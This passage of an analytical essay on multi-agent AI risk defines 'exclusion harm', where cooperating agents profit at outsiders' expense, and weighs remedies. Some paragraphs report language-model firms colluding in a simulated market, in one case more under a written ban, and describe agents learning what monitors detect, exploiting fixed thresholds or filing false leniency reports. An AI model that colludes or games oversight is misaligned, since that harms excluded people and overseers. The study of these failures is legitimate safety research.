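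How convincing this is depends on what we expect of an agent. Hammond and colleagues call an agent aligned if it follows its principal's values, so by their definition the freight agents are perfectly aligned. Other writers also require the agent's behaviour to be good. Gabriel and colleagues (2024), whom Hammond and colleagues cite, want AI systems that don't unjustifiably favour the user, the developer or any part of society over the others. By that standard, agents that ignored 1,200 households were misaligned, and the harm would belong to the alignment problem, which the classification leaves out.

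The objection would also exclude some failures already on the list, because they include outcomes in which the agents work as their owners intended. Pricing software that learns to keep petrol expensive is doing its job well, and Pierucci and colleagues call only one of the three failures, miscoordination, a "proper failure".

### What a separate category would change

A separate category could still be useful if exclusion harm has different signs, different culprits or different remedies from the failures already listed.

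The signs of this failure clearly differ from those of the others. Tests for the other failures compare what the agents achieved with the best they could have done, or with what competition would have allowed. The freight agents earned 12 out of a possible 12 and were never meant to compete, so neither comparison reveals a problem. The residents' loss of 15 shows up only if someone measures the effects on people outside the negotiation.

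Listing more kinds of failure doesn't necessarily help. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (2026) distinguishes 20 ways that interactions between agents go wrong, such as an agent submitting its work before getting an answer to a question it asked another agent. It defines all 20 relative to the agent's own principal and the mechanism under which the agents interact. The freight agents served their principals and broke no rules, so by these definitions they would appear to have worked together well.

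A culprit is also harder to find in these cases than in miscoordination or collusion. When agents miscoordinate, we can usually ask who designed them or set them up, and a court can fine the members of a cartel. In the freight case, the companies kept all their promises, and the town had never set a limit on the number of trucks. In the production web, each firm could truthfully say that the outcome would have been the same without it. Hammond and colleagues note that if neither an agent's developer nor its user intended a harm or should have expected it, the law may hold neither liable.

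The most practical reason for a separate category is that remedies for the other failures can be useless or harmful here. For conflict, Hammond and colleagues recommend research on trust between agents and ways for them to reward one another for cooperating. These would only help the two companies reach the heavy-traffic deal sooner. Banning such contracts as collusion would spare the residents their loss of 15, but the town would also lose the light-traffic deal and its net gain of 7.

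An economist could object that we already have a word for the harm to the residents, "externality", and that the standard remedies for externalities include the right ones. This is a strong objection, because nothing about the freight deal would surprise an economist. But "externality" is a much wider term. It also covers smoke from a single factory and the pleasure a neighbour's garden gives passers-by, neither of which involves agents cooperating. The problem is also missing from the lists people use to test AI agents. Adding it would mostly remind testers of something economists already know.

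### Where other classifications put the production web

A new category is less necessary if an existing classification already handles these cases well. The production web is a useful case for comparing classifications, since several have an obvious place for it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, because a technology can do great harm while working as intended and without anyone abusing it. They give the example of European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables may have pushed governments to mobilise quickly and completely. They call such risks structural because they arise from the situation and its incentives, so changing one person's behaviour would change the risk little. They suggest that, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than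 what set off the snow.

The production web fits this description well. Nobody misuses anything, no machine malfunctions, and replacing one firm changes little. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes Critch's robust agent-agnostic process as essentially the same idea. It also warns against treating structural risk as a category. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone after engineers switched off its emergency brake, partly because they feared it would brake too readily and compare badly with competitors' cars. The crash was an accident with a structural cause, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

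A structural view explains how an outcome comes about but doesn't identify who loses by it. A nuclear war that neither side wanted and the closure of the wholesale market could both have structural causes, but the main parties would suffer terribly in the war, while in the supermarket case they all gain.

Critch and Russell classify large-scale harms by accountability. They first ask whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for creating the technology. If not, they classify the harm as "diffusion of responsibility", the category in which they put the production web. (Srinivasan and colleagues used the same phrase for a problem within teams of agents.) If there is such a group, they distinguish harms that its members didn't expect, harms that they expected and accepted, and harms that they intended.

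The paper's analysis of the story describes exclusion well. According to that analysis, once the automated firms can supply one another, they have no reason to protect people for the sake of production or consumption.

The category itself is less exact, because it also includes the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares within minutes. The people who lost money included the programs' own users. A freight deal on a national scale would probably belong in a different category. If one company had built the agents and knew about the noise, the harm would count as "willful indifference", as pollution does. Accountability therefore separates the production web from the freight deal, even though people lose in much the same way in both.

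*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which one sudden event destroys humanity or its prospects, from accumulative risks, in which smaller harms add up. Its accumulative scenario is set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. By then, manipulation, surveillance and attacks on household devices have also done damage.

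The production web is gradual, so it resembles an accumulative risk more than a decisive one, though only loosely. The society Kasirzadeh describes grows visibly more fragile, while the people in Critch's story grow richer for years. The main version of Critch's story also has no separate trigger, only a turning point that hardly anyone notices.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by group size into micro (two to five agents), meso (dozens to hundreds) and macro (whole systems) levels. Miscoordination, conflict and collusion all reappear at the macro level, but miscoordination is redefined there to cover agents that each do well by their own measure while their combined actions do harm, as when herders overgraze a shared pasture. Hammond and colleagues would call that conflict.

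The production web could count as miscoordination in this new sense. Bisconti and colleagues propose a gap between the agents' individual success and the performance of the whole system as a warning sign. But if performance means output, no gap would appear for many years. The freight deal belongs at the micro level because it has only two agents. The risks at that level include words that drift in meaning, secret codes and leaked data. None of these covers the freight deal, in which a well-made contract keeps the neighbours awake.

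*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) has a category for undesirable coalitions, meaning those that harm the system they belong to. Its standard example is a group that splits into opposing factions. The freight company and the warehouse don't fit this category because they harm people outside their system.

The 2026 work by Pierucci and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Bisconti's, comes closest to revising the three-way scheme. It changes how the three failures relate to one another but doesn't add a fourth. Hammond and colleagues don't seem to have revised the scheme themselves.

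Most of these classifications can accommodate the production web, so it doesn't need a new category. They are weaker on small, ordinary cases, in which a few competent agents make a lawful deal at someone else's expense. These are also the cases that researchers can test today, so exclusion harm is worth adding to a tester's list, as long as the entry doesn't include every deal that somebody dislikes.

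### A test for exclusion harm

In its plain meaning, exclusion harm is a loss that successful cooperation causes to outsiders. To make this a test, we can compare an arrangement a with what would have happened without it, b. The arrangement is a candidate if it meets three conditions:

1. People generally want parties of this kind to cooperate in this way.
2. Every party does better by its own objective: uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(b) for each party i.
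3. Somebody who is neither a party nor represented does worse: uⱼ(a) < uⱼ(b) for some outsider j.

The two inequalities are the same as in Foxabbott and colleagues' weak form of collusion, but here the victim must be an outsider and the cooperation must be of a welcome kind. If lost influence is to count as well as lost income, u has to measure more than money.

A price cartel doesn't belong in a further category, even though its members gain and their customers lose. It is collusion, because people don't want rival sellers to agree on prices.

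A fishery collapse is different because the fishing fleets wanted to preserve the stock but failed, so they lose along with everyone else. Language models often fail in this way. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which 15 models managed a shared lake, a shared pasture or industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models avoided ruining the shared resource in only 54% of cases. Villagers who depend on the lake suffer too, but from failed cooperation, which counts as conflict.

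Better cooperation could turn that conflict into exclusion harm. Suppose the villagers still catch two tonnes of fish a year from the overfished lake. The fleets' agents then agree on sensible quotas and keep all other boats off the water. The fish recover and the fleets catch more than before, but the villagers catch nothing.

The light freight deal meets all three conditions. So does the production web in its later years, if we apply the test to the whole pattern of trade. Each deal might appear harmless on its own, because a rival would take any deal that one firm turned down.

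The new bakery meets the conditions as well. People want bakeries to deal with mills and customers, and the new baker, the mill and the customers all gain. The old baker has no part in these dealings and loses the shop. A test that condemned this would condemn competition, which, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, rewards effort, brings out private information and directs resources to where they are most useful. The test therefore needs a fourth condition:

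4. The outsider's loss is wrongful or serious.

A loss is wrongful if it violates a right that the person holds or a rule that exists to protect them. It is serious if it leaves them unable to meet their basic needs, or without a real say in the decisions that govern their lives, and they have no practical way to recover. Either is enough. If the law were never updated to cover the production web, the losses it caused might not be wrongful, but running out of drinking water would still be serious. If the town had limited the street to light traffic, heavy traffic would be wrongful even though it cost each household only another $10 a month.

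| Case | Welcome kind of cooperation | Parties gain | Outsiders lose | Wrongful or serious loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price cartel | No | Yes | Yes | Wrongful | Collusion |
| Fishery collapse | Yes | No | Yes | Often serious | Conflict |
| Light freight deal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually neither | Usually not exclusion harm |
| Production web | Yes | Yes | Not at first | Serious later | Exclusion harm in the end |
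| New competitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually neither | Usually not exclusion harm |

Light traffic costs the residents $3,000 a month, or $2.50 for each of the 1,200 households. Few people would call that serious. But if the whole loss fell on the 50 households nearest the warehouse, each would lose $60 a month, and a child with asthma might lose much more. Whether the loss is serious therefore depends on how it is spread, which a total doesn't show.

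How much the parties are to blame is a separate matter. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* recommends the grades of fault that lawyers use: intending a harm, knowing that it will be a side effect, knowing that it might be one, failing to foresee it when one should have, and pure accident. Freight agents that knew about the residents would fall under the second grade, and agents that never checked whether anyone lived on the street would probably fall under the fourth, though the residents would lose the same amount of sleep in both cases.

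People will disagree about what counts as serious, and how serious the old baker's loss is depends on the rest of the economy. Suppose the baker used to earn $4,000 a month, needs $2,000 to live on and finds a job that pays $3,200. The loss is painful, but the new wage still covers the baker's needs. If machines already did every other job the baker could take, the same new bakery would leave the baker with no income, and the loss would be serious.

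## What would protect people who are left out?

A measure could protect outsiders by changing the agents, the rules they trade under, who has a say, who pays for the harm or who shares in the gains. Most of the tools researchers have tested so far help agents cooperate or stop them from colluding. Neither kind of tool applies to a contract like the one between the freight company and the warehouse, because their agents already cooperate and are not colluding.

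### Better cooperation and its limits

Tools that help agents cooperate can leave some people no better off, or worse off. In some contracts, agents promise to share what they gain from each other's help. According to *CoopEval*, some versions of these contracts rule out wasteful outcomes but can divide the gains unequally, even among the agents themselves.

Agents can also stop dealing with unreliable partners. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2025) in which this option, combined with a reputation system, raised the cooperation rate among language-model agents from 19% to 85%. But if a farmer without an agent took two days to answer each offer, the agents might drop the farmer as unreliable, and the cooperation rate among those who remained would go up.

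### Measures against collusion

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* sorts the measures people use against cartels into five groups and adapts each to AI agents.

Sanctions make an agent lose more from collusion than it gains. It might lose reward in training, access to a tool or its place in the market. Chica and colleagues (2024) penalized simulated pricing programs for above-average prices, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty rose. In practice, investigators may not be able to tell which agent caused a joint result, and a developer can alter a banned agent slightly and release it under a new name.

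Leniency programs reward the first member of a cartel to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. AI agents might abuse such a program by filing false reports against rivals, or by taking turns to collude and confess.

Agents are easier to monitor than people because they can leave detailed logs. But someone has to store and check those logs, and agents may learn what the checks detect.

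Market design removes the conditions that make collusion easy. For example, the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price plans they weren't bound to follow. But limits on communication can also hinder useful teamwork.

Governance includes independent auditors, gradual release of new systems and a switch that lets people shut agents down. It is slow when people have to review each case, and there may be millions of cases a day.

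Of the five measures, market design could do the most for the families in the supermarket example, because a town could help a new wholesaler open. The other four mostly depend on finding a broken rule or a hidden understanding.

### What enforcement can achieve

Enforcement can work well when the rule is clear. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested enforcement in a simulated Cournot market, a standard model in which companies compete by choosing how much to produce and can raise the price by producing less.

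Two companies, each run by a language model, sold the same two goods over many rounds. They often divided the market, with each company mostly making one good. Some runs had no rules against this. In others, the models' instructions banned collusion. In the rest, a simple program checked the public sales figures. If the figures suggested collusion, the program issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and, as a last resort, a suspension. Companies that changed their behavior could return to good standing.

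The researchers ran each version 90 times and scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| Rules | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban only | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The threat alone was not enough, since the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines.

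The companies' total profit also fell by about 16%, but the fines may account for part of the drop, so it doesn't show how much customers gained. The score uses the same patterns the program looked for, so the models may partly have learned to avoid those patterns. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could exploit fixed thresholds and that their two-company market leaves out contracts and new competitors.

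They give a condition under which a penalty deters collusion:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, S is the cost of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the freight case, there is nothing to violate until somebody makes a rule. Suppose the town limits the street to light traffic, and breaking the limit would earn the two companies an extra $2,000 a month. If inspectors catch one violation in four, a penalty of $8,000 is enough to offset that gain. The same kind of program could then protect the residents.

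### Agents that consider everyone affected

People who write contracts and rules can't foresee everything. A delivery contract might fix the number of trucks but not allow for the week when a school on the street holds its exams. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that when contracts can't distinguish all the situations that matter, some welfare is lost that no common set of rules can recover. Agents that weigh other people's welfare alongside their own can help reduce that loss.

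The freight agents wouldn't need to care much about the residents to protect them. Choosing light traffic costs each company $1,000 a month and spares the residents $12,000, so each agent would choose it if it gave the residents' losses more than a twelfth of the weight it gave its own company's profit. An agent that gave the two equal weight would still prefer the light deal to no deal.

However, the effect of making agents prosocial depends on who counts as "others". In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Huang and colleagues made their agents prosocial by instructing them to maximise the group's welfare. If the group consisted only of the two companies, agents with this instruction would still choose heavy traffic.

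*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes instructions that could correct this. They tell a model to list everyone involved in a situation, think of possible solutions, and work out what each person would consent to if consulted. A freight agent that did this carefully would notice the residents, but it would still be guessing what they wanted, and it might not know about the child with asthma.

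The larger difficulty is that considerate agents cost their owners money. A company could switch to an agent that ignored the neighbours and undercut its more considerate rivals. The failure of the written ban in the Cournot market also suggests that an instruction may have little effect when it conflicts with profit. Companies would be more likely to keep using considerate agents if the law required all of them to do so.

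### A say for the people affected

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* offers a practical reason to give people a say. An arrangement keeps working only while people accept it. If it bypasses the ways they can take part in decisions, they may resist it, as the residents could by blocking the street, or they may find ways around it or withdraw until it collapses.

But this reasoning applies only to people whose resistance would matter. The families who used the wholesale market can't hurt the farms by boycotting them, because the farms no longer sell to those families. In the later stages of the production web, hardly anyone could do the companies much harm.

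A veto would be stronger, but it could block good deals too. Suppose each of the 1,200 households had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of refusing a deal, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refused would be 70%. A majority vote avoids this problem, but 1,150 households could accept a small payment while the 50 nearest the warehouse lost sleep. A vote would therefore work better if the worst-affected households also had a guaranteed right to compensation. Waiting for the result would slow the agents down somewhat.

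Online, the current dispute is mostly about people who do have agents. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, propose three principles for websites that want to keep agents out:

- People who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent to use it for them.
- Websites should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should identify themselves and the people who authorised them.
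- Websites should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means that works.

The principles mainly protect users, but outsiders could benefit too. Identification would help someone harmed by an agent know whom to complain to. Pattison and colleagues also accept restrictions that protect third parties' privacy or preserve places meant for humans, such as support groups. Open access also has drawbacks for websites. Platforms told the researchers that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person, and agents don't look at the advertisements that pay for many sites.

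### Making the parties pay

If the companies had to compensate the residents in full, they would choose light traffic, because heavy traffic would lose them money. A tax of $15,000 a month on heavy traffic and $3,000 on light traffic would lead to the same choice, but the money would go to the town, which might not pass it on to the residents.

Liability works only if somebody can trace the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats records that link an agent's decisions to its actions as a precondition for any liability rule. These records matter more for agents than for human clerks, because an agent might place forty orders before anyone checks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists systems for identifying agents and remedying their behaviour as a research priority, but finds it unclear whether institutions will adapt fast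 enough.

Several agents may also cause harm together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest in *Virtual Agent Economies* that the law could treat such a group as a single accountable entity, much as it treats a corporation.

Even with good records, few residents would sue over $10 a month. If the companies expected to pay only a tenth of the damage, they would earn $10,500 a month with heavy traffic and $9,700 with light traffic, so they would keep the traffic heavy. Liability would also do little for the self-employed drivers, since companies don't usually owe damages to people they stop hiring.

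For lost work, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation. Since each firm in their model bears only 1/N of the lost sales, the tax should equal the part that falls on other firms:

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

where ℓ is the spending lost for each automated task. In the example with seven firms, ℓ is $35 for every $100 of wages that a firm automates away. The tax is therefore $30, and it reduces automation from 65% of tasks to the 35% at which joint profit is highest.

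At that level, the tax raises $10.50 for every $100 that a firm originally paid in wages. Suppose the government divides the revenue equally among all workers, who spend half of it on the firms' products. Workers' income would be about $86, compared with $54.50 without the tax. Each firm's profit would be about $0.90 above its starting level, instead of $1.60 above it without the tax. The owners would therefore have a reason to oppose the tax unless they got some of the revenue back.

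The tax rate doesn't have to be exact. In this example, a tax half as large would recover three-quarters of the joint profit lost to excessive automation, provided the revenue went back to the firms. But the government would need to measure automation, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, the right policy in the model would be a subsidy instead.

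The $30 tax also corrects only for the harm firms do to one another. A planner who gave workers' incomes a fifth of the weight wanted 17.5% automation, which would require a tax of $47.50.

### Limiting how agent markets connect to the human economy

Tomašev and colleagues call an agent market permeable if it and the outside economy can easily affect each other. They suggest that agents could trade in a separate currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money. Automated overseers would watch the market and freeze suspicious transactions, and human experts would review the hardest cases.

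Barriers between a market of AI agents and the rest of the economy are mainly meant to stop a crash among agents from spreading. Some risk would always remain, because a market with no connection to the outside would be useless. Each barrier also prevents some worthwhile trade. No company or country can decide by itself how open the whole agent economy will be. If one platform imposes strict limits, its customers may move to another.

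Limits on how agents' deals take effect in the physical world might protect outsiders more than a separate currency, which wouldn't keep trucks off the street. For example, a rule could require a month's notice before a new delivery schedule starts, which would give the residents' association time to meet. A limit on exchanging agents' money for land could slow the rise in rents that makes food expensive, though companies could still buy land with ordinary money they already held.

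Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small trials, such as a university's energy grid, a farming district's water supply or a city's autonomous delivery vehicles. The delivery trial could closely resemble the freight case if its organisers also measured the noise in people's homes.

### Agents and incomes for everyone

People with weaker agents got worse deals in the trials by Zhu and colleagues, so giving everybody a good basic agent would remove one disadvantage. Tomašev and colleagues consider giving each user the same starting budget of agent currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The idea is based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work on fairness. The result would be fair, in Dworkin's sense, if nobody preferred another person's purchases and unspent currency to their own.

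A better agent could still spend the same budget more skilfully. The scheme would also need a way to verify that each account belonged to a different person, which might involve scanning people's eyes. And as Tomašev and colleagues point out, it assumes that everyone takes part, so people who have no agent, or don't want one, would need other protection.

Income from taxes or shares would reach people whether or not they used an agent. But in the layoff model, a basic income or a tax on profits doesn't slow automation. If a firm keeps 80% of its profit, the most profitable level of automation is the same as if it kept everything. Giving workers a share of the profits reduces automation only slightly. In the seven-firm example, firms that paid all their profits to workers would still automate about 61% of their tasks, compared with 65% without profit sharing.

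Such payments are still useful, because displaced workers need an income even if automation continues. Tomašev and colleagues recommend unemployment insurance, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and a negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings are low. They also recommend retraining, but cite evidence that it has been of limited help to displaced workers. All these payments last only as long as a government is able and willing to make them.

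### What we could measure early

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) concludes that no single indicator can describe an economy of agents and robots. Existing statistics cover companies' investment in AI ($252.3 billion in 2024), their use of AI, the number of robots and data centres' electricity use. These help show how fast the technology is spreading, but not who loses from it. Four other measures would come closer to showing who loses.

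| What to measure | What figures exist | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transactions with no human party | Counts for some payment systems, such as x402, but apparently no share for a whole economy | A payment record may not show whether a person approved the deal |
| Labour's share of income | Official figures, which for American businesses go back to 1947 | It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI |
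| People's ability to reverse an automated decision | Apparently no regular series | A successful appeal may come too late |
| Who bears the losses in agent trials | Results for buyers and sellers, but very few for outsiders | Experiments may not resemble real markets |

Measuring whether people can reverse a decision takes more than counting successful appeals. Suppose landlords' AI agents wrongly reject 200 tenants. Fifty of them appeal and 40 win, but by then 25 of the 40 flats have gone to someone else. The success rate for appeals is 80%, yet only 15 of the 200 tenants get the flat they should have had.

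*Choose Your Agent* (2026) provides a useful design for trials. Three people trade coloured chips, which are worth different amounts to each of them, and can get help from AI. Each trade between two players changes which trades are available to the third, so researchers can measure how a deal affects someone who took no part in it. The third player is only partly excluded, because they can still trade on other turns. To get closer to complete exclusion, researchers could add a person who can't trade at all and give the agents a choice between a more harmful deal and a less harmful one.

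### Slowing competition, or sharing the gains

Some writers want to reduce the pressure to automate before people lose much influence. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax would do this within a country. Critch's story suggests that countries would also have to act together, because those that relaxed their rules would attract automated firms.

Others would let the economy grow and share out the proceeds. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity called an A-corp, through which the law could assign liability for what AI agents do. One objection is that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. The paper replies that AI will become a larger part of the economy anyway, that governments already have well-understood tools against inequality, and that the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment are political.

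The disagreement is partly about whether those tools will still work later. Suppose an economy grows by 6% a year without restraints and by 4% with them. After 20 years, it would be 3.2 times its original size in the first case and 2.2 times in the second. If people receive the same fraction of output either way, they get 46% more from the faster economy.

Suppose those payments are certain to continue under restraint, but may stop in the faster economy and leave people with nothing. On average, people would do better with faster growth only if the payments had more than a 68% chance of continuing. Someone who would starve without them might want much better odds.

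These numbers are invented, and restraint could cost far less than two percentage points a year. In the layoff model, a moderate tax even raises firms' combined profit if they get the revenue back. But restraint doesn't make payments certain either. A country that slowed down alone might lose its companies to its neighbours, along with the income it had planned to share.

People who favour growth could make their plan safer by giving everyone a legal claim to some of the gains early. A law that gave everyone shares in AI companies, or a permanent right to some income from land, would be easier to pass while governments still depended on workers' taxes and companies still needed their labour. A promise to share the gains in 20 years would depend on people keeping enough power to enforce it.
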